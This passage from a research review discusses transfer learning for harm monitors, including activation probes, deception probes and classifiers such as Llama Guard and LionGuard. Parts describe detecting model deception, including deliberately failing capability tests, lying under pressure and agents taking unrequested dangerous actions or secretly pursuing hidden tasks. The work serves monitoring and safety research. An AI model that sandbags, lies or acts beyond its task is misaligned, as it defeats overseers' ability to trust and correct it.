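With ten positives, Tian and Feng's rule accepts nearly every source, so it offers little protection against unhelpful ones. The stricter rule does better on sources with a large effect, but for a small effect it is only moderately better than chance. It is therefore hardest to identify which categories' data would help a rare category, even though rare categories have the most to gain from that data.

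Adding 1,750 harmless texts makes the test worse unless the operator changes how the loss is averaged, because the ten positives are then only 0.6% of the data. If a source raised the loss on every gambling request by 3, enough to move a score from 0.90 to 0.04, the average loss would rise by only 0.017. The smallest possible allowance is 0.02, so the source would pass. Giving the positives and the negatives equal total weight fixes this, but the noise from having only ten positives remains.

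Hanneke and Xu (2026) prove in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that no method can always find the best combination of sources from the data alone, however many examples each source has. This holds even if the same classifier is best for every source. Their proof requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of examples per source, so the result does not directly apply to an operator with a dozen categories. They conclude that better methods need outside information, such as which sources are most relevant to the target. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) makes the related point that the choice of model should ideally not depend on scarce target data alone.

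Pooling every source is sometimes good enough. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) shows that complete pooling works if a fixed share of all the examples comes from closely related sources, but warns that it is not safe in general. In a harm policy, meeting this condition depends mostly on whether the few largest categories resemble the target.

### What newer methods add

Yin and colleagues group the sources instead of only accepting or rejecting them. They fit each source and the target separately, then cluster them by the distances between the resulting weights. Their method then fits all accepted sources together, corrects that fit using the target's own group, and corrects it again using the target alone. They prove that its error bound is never worse than that of the two-step method, up to constants, and is lower when the target belongs to a tight group.

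They tested it on a problem with few positives, using the records of 636,758 patients at 27 hospitals in Connecticut to predict suicide attempts within a year. Each hospital recorded between 12 and 362 attempts. The table gives AUC, averaged over ten random splits.

| Hospital | Attempts | Target only | Two-step | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 27 | 65 | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
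| Hospital 18 | 29 | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.805 |
| Hospital 27 | 15 | 0.442 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| Hospital 6 | under 20 | 0.500 | at least 0.598 | 0.568 |

Transfer helped most where attempts were rare, and most of the gain came from the two-step method. The numbers for the smallest hospitals are rough because each test set has only three attempts, a fifth of 15. The setting also favours transfer, since the hospitals' models all predict the same outcome from the same kind of record, whereas harm categories are different outcomes.

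At hospital 6, grouping did worse than the plain two-step method. The target-only model there gave every patient the same risk, which means that all its weights were zero. Its distance to another hospital's model then depends only on how large that hospital's weights are, not on how similar the two hospitals are. A gambling detector trained on ten positives could have the same problem, because grouping relies on the target-only fit that transfer is supposed to replace.

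*When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) gives a method for choosing how much data to borrow as well as where to borrow it from. The method adds source examples in small batches and stops when the estimated gain, minus a margin for uncertainty, is no longer positive. In simulations, it never did worse than using the target data alone. On two real data sets, most of the methods compared, including a multilevel model, performed about equally, and the main benefit was avoiding large losses. The margin was 0.01 standard deviations, but the paper's 95% guarantee would require about 4.4. The method also uses around 50 target examples for validation, while the gambling category has only about 10 positives.

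The categories closest to a rare harm are often rare themselves, as with chemical and nuclear weapons. Most existing methods don't suit such small sources, so *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) develops a method for them. Sometimes only part of a source is useful. *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (2025) matches subgroups within each data set, which for gambling might mean borrowing the betting scams from the fraud category and leaving out the phishing.

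Fu and Jiang (2025), in *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model*, handle features that move together because of a few hidden common factors, as the entries of h(x) may do. They estimate those factors and remove them from the features before applying transfer learning. Some error remains however much data they use, because different weights can produce the same observations. This error is of order q/D² in squared distance, which is tiny for a probe with thousands of weights.

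The closest parallel for harm categories may be *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (2026), which borrows information across different medical outcomes. Its method learns a few risk patterns that several outcomes share, then lets the target population differ from them. None of these methods fully protects against a bad source, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists keeping transfer reliable when sources are badly mismatched as an open problem.

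### Judging relatedness without many target examples

The operator can look for outside information in the policy, in the wording of the requests, or in the scores of existing detectors.

The policy already groups its categories, so using those groups takes no extra work and none of the ten positives. But these groups, like the group levels of a multilevel model, may not be the ones that matter for a detector. The Connecticut hospitals fell into two communities whose members could usefully share data with each other, and each of the state's two largest health systems had hospitals in both. Useful sources may also lie outside the target's group. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) studies transfer between monitoring tasks as different as chemical and cyber harm.

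Grouping categories also treats relatedness as symmetric, although one category may help with learning another more than the reverse. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) measures relatedness in one direction with a "transfer exponent", which describes how well low error on the source guarantees low error on the target. Ignoring constants, n source examples with exponent γ are about as useful as n^(1/γ) target examples. The 7,621 cybercrime examples would be about as useful as 87 gambling examples at an exponent of 2 and only nine at an exponent of 4. The exponent from gambling to cybercrime could be quite different.

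Text similarity is easy to calculate. The operator uses a language model to convert each request into a vector, then compares the average vectors of two categories. This works on unlabelled traffic, but it ignores any labels that exist. Harmless questions about betting law would look closer to the gambling requests than any fraud request does, although they belong on the other side of the boundary. Fraud and gambling requests could also share few words and still need similar weights. *Help Me Help You* (2024) likewise criticises tests that use only unlabelled target data for ignoring labels even when some exist.

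Comparing detectors uses the labels again. *Transfer learning via Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) builds on the correlation between the target's and the source's weights. Noise in the weights lowers the measured correlation. Suppose that with ten positives, the noise in the gambling weights has three times the squared length of the true weights. A true correlation of 0.8 with the fraud detector would then be measured as about 0.4. With 200 positives, the squared length of the noise would be a twentieth as large, and the measured correlation would be about 0.75. If the noise is unrelated to every source, it lowers all the correlations by the same factor, so their order may not change, but a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 would wrongly reject fraud when there are only ten positives.

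The operator can test each source without fitting a gambling detector by running the source's own detector on the ten gambling requests and some harmless texts, then calculating the AUC. At an AUC of 0.80, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.08 with ten positives and 0.02 with 200. Ten positives are therefore enough to identify a useless source, but not to tell a good one from a fairly good one. As in training, harmless questions about gambling make better negatives than general texts, because a detector may respond only to phrasing.

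Comparing the order of scores within one category is safer than comparing their values across categories. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested a probe for unsafe actions by AI agents under attack. The probe had an AUC of 0.756 on one set of new cases and 0.837 on another, but its AUC on the combined sets was lower than either because the scores were on different scales. Correlating raw scores over several categories can mislead for the same reason. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the correlation mostly reflects how two detectors score harmless texts.

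These substitutes use few or no gambling labels, so an operator can use them to shortlist sources and save the ten positives for rejecting those that clearly fail. A shorter list also lowers the chance of wrongly accepting a source. If every candidate raised the loss by 0.10 and the tests were independent, Yin and colleagues' first-stage rule would accept at least one 86% of the time with 14 candidates and 35% of the time with three.

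## What activation probes show about shared and separate harm signals

An operator with ten positive examples of gambling can hardly measure how similar a gambling probe's weights are to those of other probes. Researchers have measured this similarity for categories with more data. Their results indicate how much different harms have in common inside a language model, and therefore how much pooling could help.

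The usual measure of similarity between two directions in h(x) is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. Under the multilevel model, the cosine between two categories' weights is roughly ρ, the share of the weights' variance common to all categories. A cosine of 0.5 means τ equals s, and a cosine of 0.95 means τ is less than a quarter of s. Huggins and Tenenbaum's condition for preferring a multilevel model is an angle below about 41 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.75.

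### One component for 55 kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained the 55 subcategory probes described earlier as an example of no pooling. They trained a set of probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, as the harmless examples. They then applied a singular value decomposition to each layer's 55 weight vectors. At every layer except the second-to-last, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. If all the vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine, a 95% share would correspond to a cosine of about 0.95.

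This result appears to favour nearly complete pooling, though other results in the same paper make that reading doubtful. With nearly complete pooling, a monitor for a rare kind of harm would use the common direction, and its own ten positive examples would hardly matter.

The probes' test accuracy averaged 90% and barely varied between subcategories. But each probe had only 20 prompts, and Shah and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing. With two test prompts, accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, yet the lowest reported figure is about 84%. They therefore probably split the data by token, in which case tokens from the same prompt could appear in both the training and test data.

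Accuracy was much lower on prompts from other sources. The researchers combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt, then tested this detector on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, where guessing would give 0.50. It did better at the middle layers, while at the early and late layers it classified many harmful prompts as safe. A general harm detector should easily tell harmful requests from mathematics problems, so much of what the probes learned was probably specific to their training prompts.

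The highest-scoring words also suggest that two probes can be very similar without either having much to do with the harm it is meant to detect. The weapons probe at one layer and the data theft probe at another share nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise".

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new weights also had a dominant component, with at least 84% of their squared length at every layer. At least two directions therefore separate the harmful prompts from the Alpaca ones. The 95% figure describes only the direction that training happened to find, so it doesn't show what else the categories share or keep separate.

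Finally, the researchers clustered the original weight vectors and compared the clusters with the broader harm groups in the data set's taxonomy. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers. The taxonomy may be a poor guide to how the model represents harm, or the differences between weight vectors may be mostly noise because each probe had only ten harmful prompts. Training several probes on different prompts from the same subcategory would help to distinguish these explanations.

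### How shared harmless prompts create similarity

All 55 probes compare harmful prompts with the same kind of harmless prompts, which alone can make their weights similar. The effect is easiest to see in a probe whose direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones.

Suppose the averages for gambling, fraud and harmless prompts are equally far from one another, so that they form an equilateral triangle. The gambling and fraud directions are the two sides that meet at the harmless corner. They are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, although gambling is no closer to fraud than it is to the harmless prompts. More generally, if the two harmful averages are a distance a apart and each is a distance L from the harmless one, then

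cosine = 1 − a² / (2L²).

A cosine of 0.95 requires only that the harmless prompts lie about three times as far from each kind of harm as the kinds of harm lie from each other. This is quite plausible when the harmful prompts all come from one collection of questions and the harmless ones from a collection of general instructions. A logistic probe's weights also depend on the harmless prompts in its training data, though they are not exactly a difference of averages.

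This kind of similarity can still be useful, because a monitor has to separate every harm category from the same ordinary traffic. Whatever distinguishes harmful requests in general from that traffic will also help a gambling probe, though it will not help the probe tell a harmful gambling request from a question about betting law.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Shah and colleagues. It covers 11 kinds of request that a model should not simply carry out. Seven concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer or need an ability the model lacks.

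For each of 11 categories of prompt, one study averaged the activations of Gemma 2 9B over 32 prompts and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones, using the activations just before the model starts to answer. The cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Clustering put the seven safety and policy categories in one group and the other four in a second. One safety category came from the same data set as those four and still joined the safety group, so the clusters do not simply follow the source of the prompts. They do not follow subject matter either, since every category covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11.

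A harm policy would contain only categories from the safety group, so the range of 0.4 to 0.6 understates the similarity that matters for a harm monitor. Joad and colleagues publish all the pairwise cosines, so readers can average them by type. Four of the harm categories come from SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. These four share a pool of harmless prompts with every other category except XSTest, a test set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

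| Directions compared | Harmless prompts | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench harms with one another | Same pool | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| SorryBench harms with the four non-safety kinds | Same pool | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| XSTest with the SorryBench harms | Different | 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| XSTest with the four non-safety kinds | Different | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.24 |

The average cosine of 0.48 between hate speech or crime and categories such as incomplete requests is close to the 0.5 expected from the equilateral triangle, so the shared harmless prompts are enough to explain it. When the harmless prompts differ, the average drops to 0.12. But the XSTest direction has an average cosine of 0.54 with the SorryBench harms, even though its harmful and harmless prompts both come from a different source. This is good evidence that different harms share a signal in this model.

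The cleanest comparison may be between XSTest and WildGuardMix, a general collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Each takes both its harmful and harmless prompts from one source, so differences between data sets cannot produce its direction. The cosine between the two directions is 0.63, lower than the 0.81 among the SorryBench harms, which share a source and a pool of harmless prompts.

The shared signal could be the model's decision to refuse rather than the harm itself, because the activations come from just before the answer. A monitor that relied on such a signal would miss harmful requests that the model was about to answer. As a partial check, Joad and colleagues calculated another direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. Its cosine with their general harm direction was only about 0.10, so the harm direction reflects more than refusal.

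### Noise within a category and differences between categories

Noise can also lower the cosine between two estimated directions. If one estimate has a cosine of r with its true direction and the other has a cosine of q with its own, the measured cosine between them is about r · q times the true one. Before concluding that two categories differ, a researcher needs to know how closely directions estimated from two samples of the same category agree.

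Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts from each category and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine within a category was between 0.956 and 0.990. These figures are somewhat too high because the samples overlap. For example, only 47 hate speech prompts were available, so any two samples of 32 share at least 17 prompts.

A further test avoids this problem. From a pool of nearly 12,000 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,000 harmless ones that it answered, the researchers drew non-overlapping samples, each with 32 prompts of each kind. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction for the whole pool. The expected cosine between two samples is therefore about 0.96², or 0.92, and a separate split-half test gave that value. Correcting for this much noise raises a measured cosine of 0.50 only to 0.54, so noise explains very little of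 the difference between categories. At the high end of the range, the cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes is as high as two samples from a single category would give, so the two are almost the same category by this measure.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the noise in a direction computed from ten positives. A cosine of 0.96 means that the noise's squared length is about 8.5% of the true direction's. With ten positives and a very large number of harmless prompts, the noise variance is proportional to 1/10 instead of 1/32 + 1/32, so the figure rises to about 13.6%. If the true direction has a squared length of 1, a common direction shared to the extent ρ has an expected squared error of 1 − ρ. The weight formula then combines the information from the ten positives with the information from the common direction.

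| Cosine between categories | Error, common direction only | Error, ten positives only | Error, partial pooling | Weight on the ten positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (Shah and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.81 (SorryBench harms) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.63 (XSTest and WildGuardMix) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

At a cosine of 0.95, the common direction alone is nearly as good as partial pooling. At 0.81, the ten positives alone are better than the common direction, and partial pooling reduces their error by about 40%. At 0.63, it reduces that error by about a quarter. Pooling helps in all three cases, but the operator should rely on it much less if the harms resemble the XSTest comparison than if they resemble the 55 probes.

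The calculation assumes that the operator knows the common direction exactly, and it probably overstates how useful the ten positives are. Joad and colleagues drew their prompts at random from large, varied collections, whereas the gambling requests came from a single cluster of traffic. A logistic probe with thousands of weights can also be noisier than a difference of averages. A direction can also be very stable across samples but track only topic or phrasing, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did.

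### Sixteen kinds of deception

Operators care about how well probes detect harm, which the cosine similarity between probe weights does not measure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares general and specialised probes on one broad harm, deception by the model itself.

Natarajan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and trained a logistic probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. Changing the wording of the instructions produces a probe for a particular kind of deception. They used 16 pairs of instructions for specific kinds, such as white lies, concealment and forgery; seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking;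 and 34 pairs that expressed honesty and dishonesty in general terms.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. Some instructions may produce better probes for every kind of deception, so this result alone does not show that the kinds differ.

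The researchers then tested the probes on ten data sets of deceptive and honest answers. The baseline probe, which used a generic instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe had an average of 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe separately for each data set raised the average to 0.797.

| Data set | Baseline AUC | Best specialised probe |
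|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately failing a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The largest gain came from lies about known facts, where the baseline was worse than guessing. It tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies, so reversing its scores alone would have produced an AUC of 0.626. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software faults. The baseline probe flagged the answer, while the probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline may score true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

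The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best probe for each data set after seeing the results on that data set, so some of the gain is luck. If 16 probes all had a true AUC of 0.7 and independent errors, the best of them would beat a typical one by about 0.06 on a data set of 200 answers and by about 0.13 on the smallest data set, which has 54. The real probes' scores are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but probably not negligible. The figure for the best single probe is too low, because Natarajan and colleagues chose that probe on examples from only three of the data sets, and the baseline was already close to perfect on one of those.

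Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. In one, the researchers chose the best specialised probe on half of a data set and ranked all 16 probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. For most of the data sets, however, half is around 60 to 280 labelled answers, far more than a new category has.

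The other test used artificial data with a known kind of deception, so the researchers could decide in advance which probe should work. The matched probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 kinds. If neither type of probe were better, a result at least that good would occur about 4% of the time. The matched probe was among the three best on eight kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance. Many of the other probes also scored well on several kinds, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes partly detect a general intention to deceive.

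The researchers sorted the probes into five clusters, one of which contained only the controls. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.85 between their scores. Concealment, outright lies and four other kinds of deception formed another, at 0.53, and backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed a third, at 0.59. Inventing evidence was in a cluster by itself. Few people would group white lies with forgery, or separate forgery from inventing evidence, so a multilevel model with these clusters as its groups might do better than one that followed an ordinary taxonomy of deception.

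Probes trained on the target data did much better than any of these. Trained on 80% of a data set and tested on the rest, they reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. Because the splits were random, these probes may have learned the quirks of their own data set. But the gap between 0.797 and 0.993 is nearly twice the gap between the baseline and the best specialised probes, so examples of the target appear to help more than a well-chosen related detector. Partial pooling would combine the two sources, which the study did not do.

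### Transfer can depend on the direction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. While the model was answering, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of lie was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for leaving out important facts. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.01. At the last token before the answer, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01, so the measured similarity depends heavily on where in the text a probe reads the activations.

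Probes transferred from instructed lies to spontaneous lies despite a cosine near 0.5. On spontaneous lies, a probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.981, and the best probe trained on instructed lies had 0.918. If the activations varied equally in every direction, a cosine of 0.5 would halve the separation between lies and honest answers, and AUC would fall from 0.98 to about 0.85. The actual drop was smaller, so the cosine is only a rough guide to how well a probe will transfer.

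Transfer in the other direction was almost perfect. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 98% on instructed lies, compared with 100% for probes trained on instructed lies. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also detects the more obvious kind. If so, a source category with subtle, varied examples may be more useful to an operator than a larger one with blatant examples.

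Identifying the kind of lie transferred much less well than detecting a lie. A classifier trained on instructed lies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it labelled 99.5% of honest answers correctly. When trained on spontaneous lies, it recognised 92.5% of the fabrications and 77% of the omissions. Learning the part of the signal that separates one kind of lie from another therefore seems to require data from the target setting. A monitor needs that data only if it has to name the category as well as raise an alarm.

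Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four larger open models and also tested them on kinds of lie absent from the training data. Larger probes continued to help with the unseen kinds, but access to more hidden layers did not always help. A layer or probe design chosen on the large categories may therefore not suit a new one.

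### Broad probes and probes for a single harm

Some probes for a single harm are trained on so much data that they need little information from other harm categories. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. Its training set had about a million labelled pieces of conversation, of which about 234,000 were harmful. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces.

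Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data, and conversations from real deployments were harder than synthetic ones. So even within a single harm category, examples from one setting cannot fully replace examples from another.

The labelling policy helps explain why so much data is useful. Under it, writing a security patch is harmless, stealing passwords is harmful, and scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is an attack. A shared harm signal is unlikely to capture distinctions this specific. Alfano and colleagues expect other harms, such as help with biological weapons, to need separate training data, policies and evaluations, but they did not test the cyber probe on other harms.

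McKenzie and colleagues take the opposite approach and train one probe for a broad concept. Their "high-stakes" label covers any conversation that might lead to significant harm, whatever its subject. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on six outside data sets, which included medical notes, mental health conversations, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Its average AUC was above 0.91, so a single direction can carry useful information across very different subjects. But a high-stakes conversation need not involve harmful intent, as when a patient asks about chest pain.

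In the experiment most relevant here, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the broad probe on a few examples from one of the outside data sets. Just 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved it. When there were few examples, this method gave much better results than training a probe on them alone, and it was still slightly better with 256. It also did slightly better than training on the original and outside data together from the start.

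This is close to the two-step version of partial pooling, which corrects a general monitor's weights. The experiment doesn't explicitly penalise departures from the broad probe, but the further training is short, which limits how far the weights can move. The smallest test, with 16 positives, is also close in size to the gambling category.

However, the target in these experiments was a new kind of text with the same label. Gambling would be a new kind of harm, with its own boundary between what the policy allows and forbids. McKenzie and colleagues write that developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, which they consider a significant practical difficulty.

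## What text classifiers show about transfer between harm categories

Researchers usually train a probe on one harm or one broad concept. Developers of text classifiers more often train one network on many harms at once, so the categories already share data.

The practice is older than most of the probe research. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, described one moderation system for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. To find examples of rare events, the team used active learning, in which the system helps choose which texts people label next. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a small language model from Meta that receives the list of harm categories in its instructions. An operator can add a category to such a model by describing it, with or without a few examples.

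### One network with an output for each category

Unlike a probe, a text classifier also learns the layers that compute its features. If B stands for the weights of these layers and f(x; B) for the features they compute from text x, the score for category k is

p_k(x) = σ(w_k · f(x; B) + b_k).

Each category has its own w_k and b_k, while all categories share B. Training lowers the logistic penalty added up over all categories. For a single text, the derivative of that penalty with respect to the features is

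Σ_k (p_k(x) − y_k) · w_k,

where y_k is 1 if the text belongs to category k and 0 if it doesn't. Every category with a wrong score therefore pushes on the shared layers. A gambling output would use features that the cybercrime and self-harm examples had helped to shape.

Sharing some parameters across categories and keeping others separate is an implicit form of partial pooling. But the network has no τ, so the amount of pooling depends on the number of shared layers, the mix of training data and the length of training, rather than on an estimate of how much the categories differ.

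The two approaches also treat a rare category differently. In the multilevel model, the shared weights are an average in which gambling and cybercrime count equally. In the network, each category influences the shared layers through its examples, so ten gambling requests have almost no effect on B. With no gambling examples, the multilevel model would use the shared harm detector for gambling. A new gambling output on the network would score requests with its initial weights, because nothing pulls them toward the weights of the other outputs.

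A general output can fill that gap. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. An existing language model converts each text into 3,072 numbers, and two shared layers feed six category outputs and a seventh that only separates safe from unsafe. Adding the seventh output consistently improved overall F1. The seventh output alone flagged 4.2% of 43,075 test texts, and only category outputs flagged another 0.7%. On the two test sets in Singlish, the local form of English, the seventh output alone flagged 10% and 4.6% of texts. These counts don't take the true labels into account, so they don't show which output was right.

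Tan and colleagues also had to choose the data mix by hand. Average F1 was 80.3% when they trained on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3% with public English data alone and 81.5% with both. The best mix was about 85% local and 15% English. Some public data sets caused negative transfer, lowering F1 by as much as 30%, so the researchers left them out. Choosing a mix this way resembles choosing τ by cross-validation, but they judged the mix by the overall safe-or-unsafe score, so a rare category could lose accuracy without visibly changing that score.

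### Removing a harm from the training data

A classifier with one output comes close to complete pooling. Removing one kind of harm from its training data shows how much the remaining kinds can make up for the missing examples.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested a network with 86 million parameters that labels prompts safe or unsafe and marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. They removed four randomly chosen WildGuardMix topics from the training data all at once, then compared the resulting network with one trained on all the data.

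| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

For three of the topics, the other harms were an almost complete substitute, but for copyright they were not. If all the test prompts on each topic are unsafe, the copyright scores mean that the network's detection rate fell from 77% to 45%. Islam and Surdeanu don't give the number of prompts per topic, but both scores would fit a test set of 31, with 24 caught before and 14 after. The 95% Wilson interval for the lower rate would then run from 29% to 62%, which is wide but still far below the results for the other topics.

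The three successes are probably due in part to closely related topics that stayed in the training data. When disinformation was removed, a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm remained. Cyberattacks remained when fraud was removed, and hate speech remained when violence was removed. Copyright has no such closely related topic. Its wording is also less distinctive. Of the 14 topics that the researchers scored separately, copyright was the one where the network was worst at marking the telltale words, even when it had trained on copyright requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also did relatively badly on copyright.

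A request for the full text of a novel sounds harmless and is unsafe only because a rule forbids it. The same may be true of gambling requests. A question about where to place a bet has little in common with a question about weapons or malware, which could explain why Sangfor's guardrail let such requests through. An operator could check for this before training anything by running the existing monitor on the ten gambling requests. If it misses most of them, the other categories are probably a poor substitute for gambling examples.

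### From cyber harm to misbehaving agents

The classifiers described so far have a fixed set of outputs, but a language model that receives the question along with the text can be trained on one question and then applied to another. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger measured how well this training transfers to other questions.

The researchers used three Qwen3 models, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a classification rule and a text, and the model must answer "1" or "0". The score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of both answers. The training loss counts only this answer. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA.

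There were four training tasks:

- Chemical harm: 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wants help with chemical weapons.
- Cyber harm: 50,000 conversations of the same form, labelled by whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, a scam or a similar harm.
- Film reviews: 25,000 reviews, labelled positive or negative, as a deliberately unrelated task.
- Agent transcripts: records of an AI agent doing a coding job, labelled by whether it also took a dangerous action that nobody had asked for.

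The main test used agent transcripts from two software environments that were absent from the training data. In-domain training used transcripts from two other environments. Of the three other training tasks, cyber harm was the closest to the target and transferred best. Training on it raised AUC by 75% as much as in-domain training did, although the model had seen no agent transcripts.

The 75% may be slightly too low. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to give the best in-domain result on the test set itself. That favours the in-domain model, and they found that the best rate varies with the data.

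Some of what a rare category gains from the others may come from practice at answering yes-or-no questions about a text, whatever the question, rather than from similarity between the harms. In a second test, the model had to recognise when another model, while reasoning about a biology question, was secretly working on a mathematics problem. Training on film reviews helped a surprising amount. The researchers attribute this partly to the untrained model's badly calibrated scores on that data. But shifting every score by the same amount would not change AUC, so the training must also have improved the model's ranking of the examples.

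The gain did not depend on the exact wording, since rephrasing the rule or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0" left performance unchanged. Training on one-word answers about cyber harm also helped when the 8-billion-parameter model could reason at length before giving a score, raising its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94.

### Fourteen source examples for each target example

The next experiment is closer to the situation of an operator who has some target data but not enough. Martin and Roger kept the set of agent transcripts fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber conversations, giving each example its corresponding rule. Performance on both the held-out transcripts and the hidden mathematics task was still improving at 14 cyber conversations per transcript.

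Although the training mix is mostly cyber data, the language model can still learn the other task because the rule in the prompt indicates which task each example belongs to. The network can use the cyber data to improve its features and still answer the two questions differently. A single linear probe trained on the same mix would be mostly a cyber probe, which is why Tian and Feng's method needs a correction step after the pooled fit.

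A new harm category is a much more extreme case. The 14-category policy has 762 cybercrime examples for every gambling request. The absolute numbers also matter, because the experiment had thousands of transcripts and gambling has ten requests. The result supports adding related data when the target set is small by the standards of classifier training, but it is little evidence that doing so helps with a set of ten.

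An operator with few labels may have plenty of unlabelled traffic. Martin and Roger had a model label agent data by reasoning about each case, trained it to give those labels as one-word answers, and repeated the cycle five times. The resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. For gambling, an operator could use this method to label thousands of training examples from a written definition. The labels could also repeat the model's systematic errors, and where gambling is rare in the traffic, mistaken gambling labels could outnumber correct ones. The ten confirmed requests would then be most useful for checking the labels.

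### Training that erases real differences

Martin and Roger also found two ways, which they call overflowing and sticking, that training a classifier on a single task makes it worse at others.

Overflowing is when a classifier applies a broader rule than the prompt states. After training on the question "Is this a cyber attack?", a model also flagged conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, which the question excludes. This happened because every training text labelled "yes" was harmful and every one labelled "no" was acceptable, so the rules "flag harm" and "flag cyber harm" fit the labels equally well.

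Sticking is when a classifier keeps answering the question it was trained on after the prompt asks a new one. After training a model to classify harm, the researchers showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" to the harmful conversations, although it had answered the question correctly before training. Because the question never changed during training, the model could get every label right from the conversation alone, and it stopped using the question.

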